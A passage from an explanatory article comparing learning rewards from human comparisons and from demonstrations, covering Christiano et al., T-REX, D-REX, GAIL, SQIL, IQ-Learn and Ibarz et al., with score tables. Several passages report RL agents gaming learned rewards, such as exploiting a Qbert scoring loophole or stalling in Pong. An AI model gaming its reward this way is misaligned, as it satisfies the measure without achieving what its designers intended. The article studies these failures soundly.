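But DAgger requires more work from the expert. At the frame rate Christiano and colleagues used for clips, a minute of Atari play has about 880 steps, and basic DAgger needs an expert action for each one. The expert must also know what to do in positions that a good player would never reach. Supplying these actions is manageable in a driving game, where a person can hold the wheel and steer as if they had control. It is close to impossible for the Hopper robot, although anyone can see when it is falling.

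Both comparisons and demonstrations can therefore keep up with the agent's changing behavior if they are collected during training. DAgger is a strong alternative to comparisons if an expert can supply actions on demand. Comparisons have the advantage when people can see that something has gone wrong but don't know how to fix it.

Another weakness of online comparisons, shared with trial and error, is that people can judge only what the agent has already done. A cooking robot might have to use a poisonous ingredient before anyone could mark that behavior as bad. Leike and colleagues suggest asking people about hypothetical situations, but expect it would be hard to generate realistic videos of events the agent has never encountered. Describing the situations in words might be more practical.

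### The cost and information content of an answer

Comparisons are cheap to collect. Non-experts can often make them, and the contractors employed by Christiano and colleagues usually took 3 to 5 seconds.

However, each answer contains little information. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, or 1.58 bits if the person can also report a tie. Predictable answers provide less, at most 0.47 bits on average when the reward model already gives one clip a 90% chance of being preferred. Without ties, 5,000 comparisons contain at most 625 bytes. A demonstration with 100 steps and 18 possible actions per step could contain up to 417 bits, though many of these may concern how to play the game rather than what is worth achieving.

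Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparisons and demonstrations with a robot that has to cross a small grid containing a rug. The reward has three unknown weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If people never make mistakes, one comparison rules out half of the possible rewards. Both of the compared paths end at the goal, so the answer shows that going on the rug is bad but gives no information about the goal. A demonstrated path is better than every alternative, including paths that graze the rug or stop short of the goal, so it rules out rewards with the wrong sign on any of the three weights.

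One demonstration can replace many comparisons. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible trajectories, and judging one provides no information about any other. Finding the best one by comparisons would take 999 correct answers, because each answer eliminates one trajectory, while a perfect demonstrator would show it in one demonstration. Training a reward model takes far fewer comparisons when the model can generalise from some trajectories to others.

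Unlike a good demonstration, comparisons also don't show the agent a success it hasn't yet found. This fits an experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which a program requested whichever kind of feedback was expected to be most informative. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate.

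A comparison takes less effort to give than a demonstration, and more people can give one, but teaching a whole task through comparisons may not take less effort. Leike and colleagues say it is unclear whether imitation or reward modelling needs more data.

### Does learning from preferences require more experience?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that an agent trained on comparisons often doesn't need much more experience than one trained on numerical rewards, even though a comparison contains less information. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means learning from preferences.

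Wang and colleagues place an interface between a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and the people who answer comparisons. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether all these functions give roughly the same difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns this difference without asking anyone. Otherwise, it requests many comparisons of the two trajectories, converts the results into a reward difference, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

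The proof requires the true reward to belong to a known family of functions, and the algorithm to tolerate small errors in the reward. The function that converts a difference in return into the probability of a preference must also be known. Its slope must be at least some positive number α for every possible difference, so that a larger difference always makes the preference noticeably stronger. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy can be impossible to identify if this function is unknown or if people never make mistakes. The earlier choice between a certain 10 and a coin toss is an example of the problem when people never make mistakes.

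Under these assumptions, the algorithm's guarantee requires no more interaction with the environment than it does when the algorithm receives rewards directly. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complex the family of rewards is, not directly on how much experience the algorithm collects.

The number of questions can still be large. Suppose a task has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, people compare single steps, and the agent's expected return should be within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs H³SA/ε² episodes, and people have to answer H²S²A²/(α²ε²) questions. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 1 and α = 0.2, that is 400,000 episodes and 400 million answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, the general form of the bound gives about 250,000 answers. These are upper limits, and practical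 systems use far fewer comparisons, but the gap between the two bounds shows how much a simple reward can help.

The bound also becomes much worse for comparisons of long trajectories. If single-step rewards lie between 0 and 1, two steps differ by at most 1, and the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is never below 0.197. Two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, where the slope is only 0.000045. The factor 1/α² then rises from about 26 to about 485 million. When one trajectory is obviously better, people nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap.

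Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward can explain, such as when a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is then to find a von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time. If the three preferences are equally strong, choosing A, B and C with equal probability is such a policy. Finding a von Neumann winner amounts to solving a two-player game, which existing reinforcement learning methods can do in some settings.

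In all these results, the agent can ask questions as it learns. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, considers learning from comparisons that people have already made. Wang and colleagues describe this work as assuming that the dataset has good coverage. Coverage matters because even many comparisons of driving in the slow lane may not show whether the reward for using the fast lane is high or low. Wang and colleagues point out that collecting enough data to learn the whole reward in advance requires exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

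The theorems compare preferences with direct rewards and don't cover demonstrations. They show that comparisons can replace a reward without requiring more experience, but not that comparisons need less human effort than demonstrations.

### When checking is easier than doing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine how a gap between checking and doing affects learning. They start from the finding that, for language models, training a reward model on comparisons and then running reinforcement learning on its scores usually works better than training the policy directly on the same comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. This is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the new responses it scores can add any information about people's preferences.

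Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards. The version of the theorem that covers DPO also requires that the policy network can represent the best solution.

They then tested both approaches on summarising text, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm (DPO). In the direct approach, DPO trained the policy on the original comparisons. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest and lowest ranked. GPT-4o judged that the policy trained with the reward model wrote better summaries. The reward-model approach also further improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new preference labels.

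Several explanations fit the results poorly. Scoring summaries for nearly three times as many prompts made almost no difference, so the benefit probably didn't come from having more training examples. The reward model still helped when all the original comparisons came from one policy, so the benefit didn't depend on unusually varied data. The usual argument for interaction, that a learner can practise recovering from its mistakes, also applies poorly to a language model that can't change what it has already written.

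Swamy and colleagues instead propose that in many tasks the reward is simpler than the best policy. In a maze, a program can learn the reward from examples of people preferring runs that reach the exit without crossing a wall. To learn the policy directly, it needs data about the best direction in every square. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a reward model can learn the goal from too little data to learn the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would give the same result if it could search only this smaller set, assuming again that the networks can represent the solutions. They know of no way to restrict the search this way without first learning a reward.

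In summarization experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which has been cited as evidence that summaries are easier to check than to write. A much larger reward model brought no clear improvement. These results suggest that judging these summaries doesn't need a large network, but they don't directly measure how complex the reward or the best policy is.

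If a reward is simpler than a policy, that is a reason to learn the reward rather than learn the policy directly, whether the reward comes from comparisons or demonstrations. Ng and Russell made essentially the same argument in 2000 for preferring inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from demonstrations, to behavioural cloning. A better reason to use comparisons is that people may be able to recognise a good summary or backflip even when they couldn't produce one.

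## What happened when each was tried alone on games and simulated robots?

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons alone on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each task, they compared agents trained on people's answers, on synthetic labels and on the true reward.

### Comparisons on simulated robots

With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched the average performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, but training was less stable and results varied more. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as effective as synthetic labels to equally effective.

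People did better than the program on Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to walk. The researchers asked them to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The true reward for Ant also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from the instructions and not from the raters' own sense of good walking.

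The results with human feedback come from a single run per task. Contractors gave the preferences for most tasks, but one of the researchers gave them for two tasks to save time. On Hopper, a contractor did not follow the planned labelling schedule, and the agent's progress was irregular.

### Comparisons on Atari games

The games needed more labels, and results varied a lot by game. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, although they often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

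The agents trained on people's answers had 5,500 labels per game. On most games they did about as well as agents with the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as agents with 40% fewer synthetic labels (3,300). Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less effective because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and contractors labeled at uneven speeds, so that many labels covered a narrow part of the game.

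Two games don't fit this pattern. In Qbert, the player hops between cubes in a pyramid to change their colour. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, but agents trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Since the same algorithm could learn the game from synthetic comparisons, the problem was probably the human answers.

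In Enduro, the agent trained on people's preferences outperformed one that learned from the game's true score with a similar algorithm, and did about as well as DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, does with the score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking in this game, but people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The score doesn't reward that progress, and neither do synthetic labels, which treat two clips in which the agent overtakes nobody as equal.

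### Behaviours without a score

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours for which no reward existed, making the comparisons themselves. The one-legged Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for much of each run, but changes in the background disrupted it.

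The only evidence of success here is video, and the people who watched it had designed the method.

### Demonstrations with a discriminator

Learning rewards from demonstrations initially worked much worse on Atari. Tucker and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to video games, and its agents rarely beat behavioural cloning. By then, deep reinforcement learning could outperform people on about 70% of Atari games when given the score, so the obstacle was learning a reward to use in its place.

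Tucker and colleagues trained an expert on the true score, recorded eight of its runs, and gave them to AIRL. In Enduro the basic version scored zero, the same as random play, while the expert scored over 400. With larger batches of its own experience and rescaled rewards, the agent scored some points. It learned to accelerate and steer along the road but still ran into other cars.

Results were better on the simpler game of Catcher, where larger batches again made the biggest difference. Compressing the images didn't help there, perhaps because they are so simple. Standard compression networks also tended to lose small objects, such as the ball in Pong, so the reward model couldn't learn from them. Tucker and colleagues therefore designed a network that assigns each pixel to one of a few types of object, which kept the ball much sharper.

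On Enduro, human comparisons produced an agent about as good as a standard one trained on the score, while expert demonstrations produced one that crashed into traffic. But the experiments also differed in how they turned data into a reward. The one with demonstrations used a discriminator that competes with the policy, and the one with comparisons didn't, so the results don't show that demonstrations can't work in games. To find out which difference matters, we need experiments that keep the demonstrations and remove the discriminator.

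### T-REX: ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) removed it by ranking the demonstrations from worst to best. Its method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), trains a reward model to give higher-ranked trajectories a higher return, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as for comparisons. It then freezes the reward model and trains a policy on it with PPO. The reward model takes only the recorded images as input, not the demonstrator's actions.

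Ordinary imitation learning trains an agent to copy its demonstrations, while T-REX learns a reward from the differences between bad demonstrations and less bad ones. If a better Breakout player breaks more blocks than a worse one, the reward model may learn to reward breaking blocks, and an agent that maximises this reward can break more than either player did.

For each Atari game, the researchers saved an agent at 12 points during its training on the true score and recorded one full playthrough from each. They ranked the 12 playthroughs by score, which gives 66 ordered pairs, too few to train a network on images. For most games, they therefore cut 6,000 pairs of snippets from the playthroughs, each snippet 50 to 100 observations long, and assumed that the snippet from the higher-scoring playthrough was better.

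That assumption is often wrong. In Breakout, for example, more blocks may be gone late in a poor game than early in a good one. The program therefore never paired a snippet from the better game with a later snippet from the worse game. This worked better than random pairing, probably also because it encouraged rewards that rise as a game progresses. For Enduro, the agent learned nothing from short snippets, so the researchers had to use whole games with most frames left out.

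The researchers compared T-REX with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) first learns to infer which action leads from one frame to the next, and then clones the inferred actions. GAIL received the true actions. It performed badly with poor demonstrations, so the researchers gave it ten games from the agent that had produced the best demonstration. They had also tuned it on expert play in Breakout and Pong.

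| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration, BCO and GAIL on seven of the eight games, and more than doubled the best demonstration's score on four. The scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest average among three training runs. Someone without access to the true score would need another way to choose a run.

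T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five games when the rankings came from paid raters, whose rankings were much less accurate. The researchers also tried recordings of novice human players from a public dataset, again ranked by true score. T-REX's agents scored about 6,900 in Qbert, where the best novice reached 875, about 1,100 in Space Invaders, where the best reached 470, and about 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best reached 4,210. T-REX did worse than the novices in two games with mazes, scoring 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman and 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge.

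### How far the learned reward extrapolated

To see why T-REX succeeded or failed, Brown and colleagues plotted the reward model's predicted returns against the true returns. The plots included trajectories much better than any demonstration. If the reward model had learned the goal, it should have predicted higher returns for these than for anything in its training data.

The reward predictions were accurate beyond the demonstrations in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed all the aliens gone and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstrator had ever destroyed all the aliens.

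In Pong, Qbert and Hero, predicted and true returns were less closely related. The Pong agent learned to play long games without a clear winner. Christiano and colleagues saw similar endless rallies when they collected labels only at the start of training. Poor players lose faster than better ones, so game length alone can explain much of the ranking.

The Qbert agent had the highest score relative to its demonstrations, although its reward model extrapolated badly. It had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a strategy that appeared in none of the demonstrations. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward was right.

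Hero is the clearest failure. The player has to find a way through a mine, blow up walls, avoid or destroy enemies and rescue people. The best demonstration scored 13,235, and the T-REX agent scored zero. Its reward model was partly right, since the screen with the lowest predicted reward showed a bomb killing the player's character. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, and they point to similar failures in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. All three games combine a maze with several objectives, and a single ranking of 12 playthroughs gives little information about how to trade one objective against another.

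### T-REX on robots

On the robots, the researchers measured how far the agent travelled and varied the quality of the demonstrations. The best run in the worst Half-Cheetah set covered 12.5 units of distance. T-REX learned from that set to cover 46.9, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. The best run in the worst Hopper set covered 3.7, and T-REX learned from it to cover 15.1, close to the 15.9 that the true reward produced. T-REX did badly in Ant, covering 7.3 with the better demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6. Its predicted returns also matched the true ones less well there. Besides the learned reward, the agents received a hand-written penalty for large joint forces, but this penalty alone didn't make them walk.

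In all three Hopper experiments, the simulated robot trained with GAIL travelled further than the best demonstration, and in one it also travelled further than the robot trained with T-REX. This is odd because GAIL is designed to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior.

The researchers also ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better, so nobody had to judge them. On Half-Cheetah, this worked about as well as ranking by true return. The time-ordered version beat both BCO and GAIL in six of the eight robot experiments. An agent could therefore learn a reward by watching someone practise, as long as the person improves.

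### D-REX: rankings made by adding noise

The T-REX results don't give a fair comparison with GAIL, because only T-REX had rankings from the true score. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed this advantage in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), a method that starts from unranked demonstrations and makes its own ranking.

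The method first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, then runs that clone with different amounts of noise. A noise level of 0.25 means that the agent acts randomly a quarter of the time and follows the clone otherwise. For Atari, the program recorded 20 runs at each of five levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and ranked them on the assumption that runs with less noise were better. This produced 100 ranked runs from ten demonstrations. T-REX then learned a reward function from the ranked runs and trained a new policy on it.

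The assumption requires that the clone play better than random and that noise make it play worse. Brown and colleagues checked this on two robots and seven Atari games and found that scores fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a later paper on demonstrators of mixed skill, warns that the assumption may not hold in more complex domains. It also objects that T-REX and D-REX train the policy on a fixed reward, which can go wrong when the agent reaches states that the demonstrations don't contain. The paper proposes a rival method, so it benefits from pointing out these weaknesses.

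D-REX beat its best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. In Qbert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Qbert, its Atari scores were on average 39% above the best demonstration. The researchers again reported the best of three runs.

Since better players often survive longer, D-REX might have learned only that staying alive is good. To test this, the researchers trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step. D-REX did better than this agent on every game except Pong.

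They also proved a condition under which an agent is certain to outperform its demonstrator. Let the learned reward be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and let it differ from the true reward by at most δ in any state. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return must then exceed

2δ/(1 − γ) + d,

where d measures how far the features that the trained agent encounters differ from those that the best policy encounters. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 2. If d is zero, a demonstrator whose return falls 3 short leaves enough room for a guaranteed improvement, and one who falls 1 short does not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it fits the fact that T-REX and D-REX made their largest gains from poor demonstrators.

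A ranking helps make δ small. Brown and colleagues show that each comparison drawn at random would halve the remaining set of possible linear rewards, so seven would rule out about 99% of it. Drawing comparisons at random in this sense requires knowing the true reward, so D-REX uses varied amounts of noise instead.

### How bad was GAIL?

The D-REX experiments gave cloning and GAIL the same kind of task as the T-REX experiments, but GAIL did much better.

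| Game | Average demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Qbert | 770.0 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 524.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 801.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 1,122.5 |

In the T-REX experiments, GAIL scored 0.28 in Enduro, 0 in Qbert and Seaquest, and −21 in Pong, the worst possible result. Here it came close to the demonstrator in Qbert, slightly surpassed it in Beam Rider and Seaquest, and failed completely only in Breakout. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the demonstrations were different. But largely the same researchers ran both experiments within a few months, so GAIL is better described as fragile than as unable to play Atari.

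Cloning came close to the average demonstration in most games and beat it in some. So the recordings contained enough information to copy the demonstrator, at least at this modest level of play. BCO scored much lower in the T-REX experiments, possibly because it had to guess the actions.

### Imitation without a discriminator

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) ran the cleanest test of the discriminator itself. They compared GAIL with SQIL, which uses fixed rewards and so has no discriminator to train. On image-based tasks, both methods used the same demonstrations and the same kind of reinforcement learning algorithm, deep Q-learning, so only the reward differed.

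In a racing game seen from above, the car started either facing along the track, as in the demonstrations, or at right angles to it, which no demonstration showed.

| Method | Starts along the track | Starts across the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −68 | −21 |
| Cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

With the usual start, cloning and SQIL drove about as well as the expert, and GAIL drove no better than chance. The demonstrations were good enough for the other two methods, so GAIL's failure must have come from how it used them. With the unfamiliar start, the cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass, as expected from its compounding errors. SQIL learned to turn back onto the road, although no demonstration showed this.

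On the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, SQIL outperformed cloning and GAIL. This result depends on GAIL's reward function, however. The usual one, −log(1 − D), is always positive and stops when a run ends, so it rewards the agent for staying alive, whatever the demonstrator did. Reddy and colleagues removed this bias for their main comparison. When they restored it, GAIL did better than SQIL on Breakout and about as well on Space Invaders, where the agent receives an end signal each time it loses a life. Restoring the bias didn't help GAIL on the racing game.

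The same bias might explain why GAIL outperformed its demonstrators on Hopper. A hopping robot that avoids falling has more time to travel, so a bonus for staying up would help it even if the discriminator had learned little about hopping. Some of GAIL's good results may therefore depend less on the demonstrations than they seem to.

*IQ-Learn* (2021) reports higher scores from demonstrations alone. With 20 expert demonstrations per game, the algorithm took about 300,000 steps to reach the expert's level in Space Invaders and come near it in Pong and Breakout. Q-learning on the true score needed more than a million. GAIL and another adversarial method, ValueDICE, were still near random play after a million steps. A million steps is a short trial, since the T-REX agents trained for 50 million frames.

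On a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as SQIL. If IQ-Learn scored close to 1, SQIL scored about a third or less. So SQIL can outperform GAIL on Atari and still play far worse than the expert.

Adversarial methods can also fail when the input isn't images. Given a single demonstration with MuJoCo's humanoid robot, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233 and ValueDICE 645. GAIL did much better on Hopper, a much simpler robot, scoring 3,253 against the expert's 3,533. The rewards calculated from IQ-Learn on Hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, so it had learned about the reward as well as how to act.

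The early failure on Atari therefore came mainly from adversarial training. When researchers kept the demonstrations but changed the method, agents matched the demonstrator, and with rankings they often did better. But IQ-Learn needed expert recordings to play at expert level, and the experts in these tests were programs trained on the true score. No such expert would be available for a task without a reward. T-REX's main Atari tests also relied on the score, both to produce players of different quality and to rank them.

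### Inverse reinforcement learning on a road map

Demonstrations have also worked on a far larger problem than any Atari game. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns travellers' route preferences from the trips they have taken. These preferences cover hills, safety, scenery and road condition as well as time. The map has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the actions are the turns from one stretch to the next. In 2018, Arora and Doshi had considered a few dozen states a reasonable limit.

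The system uses a classic form of IRL, with no discriminator. This is possible because the dynamics are known: a turn leads to the road shown on the map, so a program can calculate routes without trial and error. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged stretches of road with only one exit, since the driver makes no choice there.

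The remaining problem is that maximum-entropy IRL has to sum over all possible routes, which takes a lot of computation. The usual calculation starts at the destination and spreads outwards one road at a time, so it takes many steps to reach a distant starting point. The researchers instead start with the best route from every point to the destination, which is already close to the answer and which an ordinary route planner can find with little computation.

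Their main algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), also allows for imperfect choices over only a limited number of steps. For the first H steps away from the recorded route, it assumes that the driver usually picks good roads but sometimes picks worse ones. After that, it assumes the driver takes the best route. RHIP is the same as maximum-entropy IRL when H is unlimited and the same as maximum margin planning when H = 0. Maximum margin planning is an older method that needs little compute but handles noisy behaviour poorly.

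The system learns a reward rather than a policy because a policy would be far too large. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, but the quality of a road mostly doesn't. On a map with 1,000 roads and three turns from each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 entries, while a table of policies for every destination needs 3 million. Google can also calculate the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request. GAIL and IQ-Learn don't fit this design because they learn a policy or a Q-function. The researchers also cite GAIL's instability.

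The researchers measured accuracy as the proportion of trips for which the proposed route exactly matched the one taken. For driving worldwide, a hand-designed reward based on travel time and penalties matched 42.8% of trips, and the learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, the gain was 24.1%.

Most of the improvement over simpler IRL came from the reward model. In a smaller test on selected cities, RHIP's accuracy for driving rose from 45.5% with a linear reward to 50.3% with a neural network combined with a sparse linear model. Maximum-entropy IRL reached 50.1% with the same combined model, so the choice of algorithm made little difference to accuracy.

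A method can match the route a person took without finding the one they would like best. The recorded trips came from people who had navigation switched on, some of whom were presumably following the app's suggestion. Their habit of following the app would look like a preference for the roads it recommends.

### Human effort

The recorded trips required no extra work from travellers, whereas someone has to spend time answering comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. Programs produced the demonstrations for most of the games and robots, so these experiments can't show how much human time a demonstration is worth. None of them gave a person the same number of hours to spend on each kind of data. In five hours, someone could record about 265,000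 steps of Atari play at the frame rate Christiano and colleagues used. A beginner's recordings would be more like the novice games that T-REX learned from than the expert games used to train IQ-Learn.

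## Does combining demonstrations with comparisons work better?

A person comparing clips can only choose among things the agent already does, and an agent trained by imitation rarely gets much better than its demonstrator. Combining the two kinds of data could help with both problems, since demonstrations would bring the agent to a level where its clips are worth comparing, and comparisons could then help it improve beyond the demonstrator. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the first large test of this combination. They also wanted to save human time, because they estimated that an hour of comparisons yields only a few hundred bits of information.

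### The Atari experiment

Ibarz and colleagues used six of the seven games from the 2017 comparison experiments, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent exploring at random rarely scores. An expert game tester recorded three to nine playthroughs of each game. At 15 steps per second, the recordings for each game total between about 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Qbert).

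The program first trains a policy to imitate the recordings, lets it play, and collects 500 comparisons of clips from that play. It trains a reward model on these comparisons, then trains the policy on the recordings again with the model's predicted rewards attached. Next, it runs 500 rounds of ordinary learning from comparisons, each with 100,000 steps of play. A full run has 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons.

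The policy learns by deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which keeps the demonstrations in its replay buffer permanently. DQfD also adds a penalty unless the demonstrator's action has a Q-value at least 1 higher than that of every other action. If the demonstrator jumped and the network gives jumping a value of 2.0 and standing still 1.5, the gap is only 0.5, so training widens it. Throughout training, this penalty pulls the agent towards the demonstrator's actions, even when the reward model gives a higher reward to something else.

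Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with automatic labels. To make the automatic labels, they paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip from the recorded demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without any human work. They also tried reducing the 6,800 comparisons to 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. They ran each condition three times, and most runs used synthetic labels.

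### Where each kind of data helped

Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none and the program reports a tie. In Hero, agents without demonstrations did not improve with more comparisons.

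Performance improved significantly with only a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The saving in Qbert was larger. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. The 1,133 comparisons take an hour and a half, and the recorded demonstrations add 84 minutes, for a total of just under three hours. This calculation treats an hour of an expert's play as equal to an hour of a contractor's judging, although the expert's time is probably harder to get.

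Adding comparisons to imitation usually helped too, but the paper's counts of the games that improved differ. The count is seven of nine in the abstract, eight in the results section (every game except Private Eye), and seven in the discussion, which refers to about 1,000 comparisons. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also used automatic labels.

The imitation baseline in these counts is DQfD without reinforcement learning, a form of behavioural cloning, so the wins don't show that the combination beats inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *IQ-Learn*, which later reached or approached expert level in three Atari games from demonstrations alone, would have been a harder baseline, though its demonstrations came from programs.

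### The agents and their demonstrators

The table below compares average scores. The agents in the third column had demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic comparisons and automatic labels. The agents in the fourth column had the same number of synthetic comparisons but no demonstrations. The last column shows DQfD trained on the game's true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Both, with automatic labels | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and true score |
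|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 3,000 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 100 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | – | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | no progress | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | no progress | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 5,800 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 1,000 | 12,400 |

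The agents beat the demonstrator in Enduro, Pong and Breakout, although Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only for the first two. The demonstrator scored higher in the other six games, often by a wide margin. Errors in the learned reward explain only part of this gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, even an agent trained on the true score reached only a seventh of the demonstrator's score.

In Hero and Seaquest, by contrast, the agents trained on the true score did far better. The Seaquest agents trained on comparisons never learned to bring their submarine to the surface. As in the 2017 experiments, a small penalty replaced the signal that a game had ended, and the agent could more than offset this penalty by staying underwater and shooting enemies. Comparisons also failed to convey how much more a rescue is worth than a hit.

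Demonstrations hurt in Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak. The agent could easily play better than the recordings, but the penalty for departing from them held it back. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the penalty during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A designer without access to the true score would have trouble telling whether removing the penalty would help.

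The automatic labels have a similar weakness. They helped in the three games with difficult exploration but hurt performance in Breakout, where the best strategy is to dig a tunnel through the blocks and bounce the ball around behind them. The demonstrator never did this.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also matters, and in Beam Rider and Enduro it made a bigger difference than adding demonstrations did. With comparisons alone, the 2017 algorithm scored about 10,000 in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro, using 5,500 synthetic labels. The newer algorithm scored 3,000 and 1,600, using 6,800 labels.

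Most of these results used synthetic labels, and labels from contractors gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. New labels also arrived throughout training, which prevented the agents from exploiting errors in the reward model for long.

### One likelihood for both kinds of data

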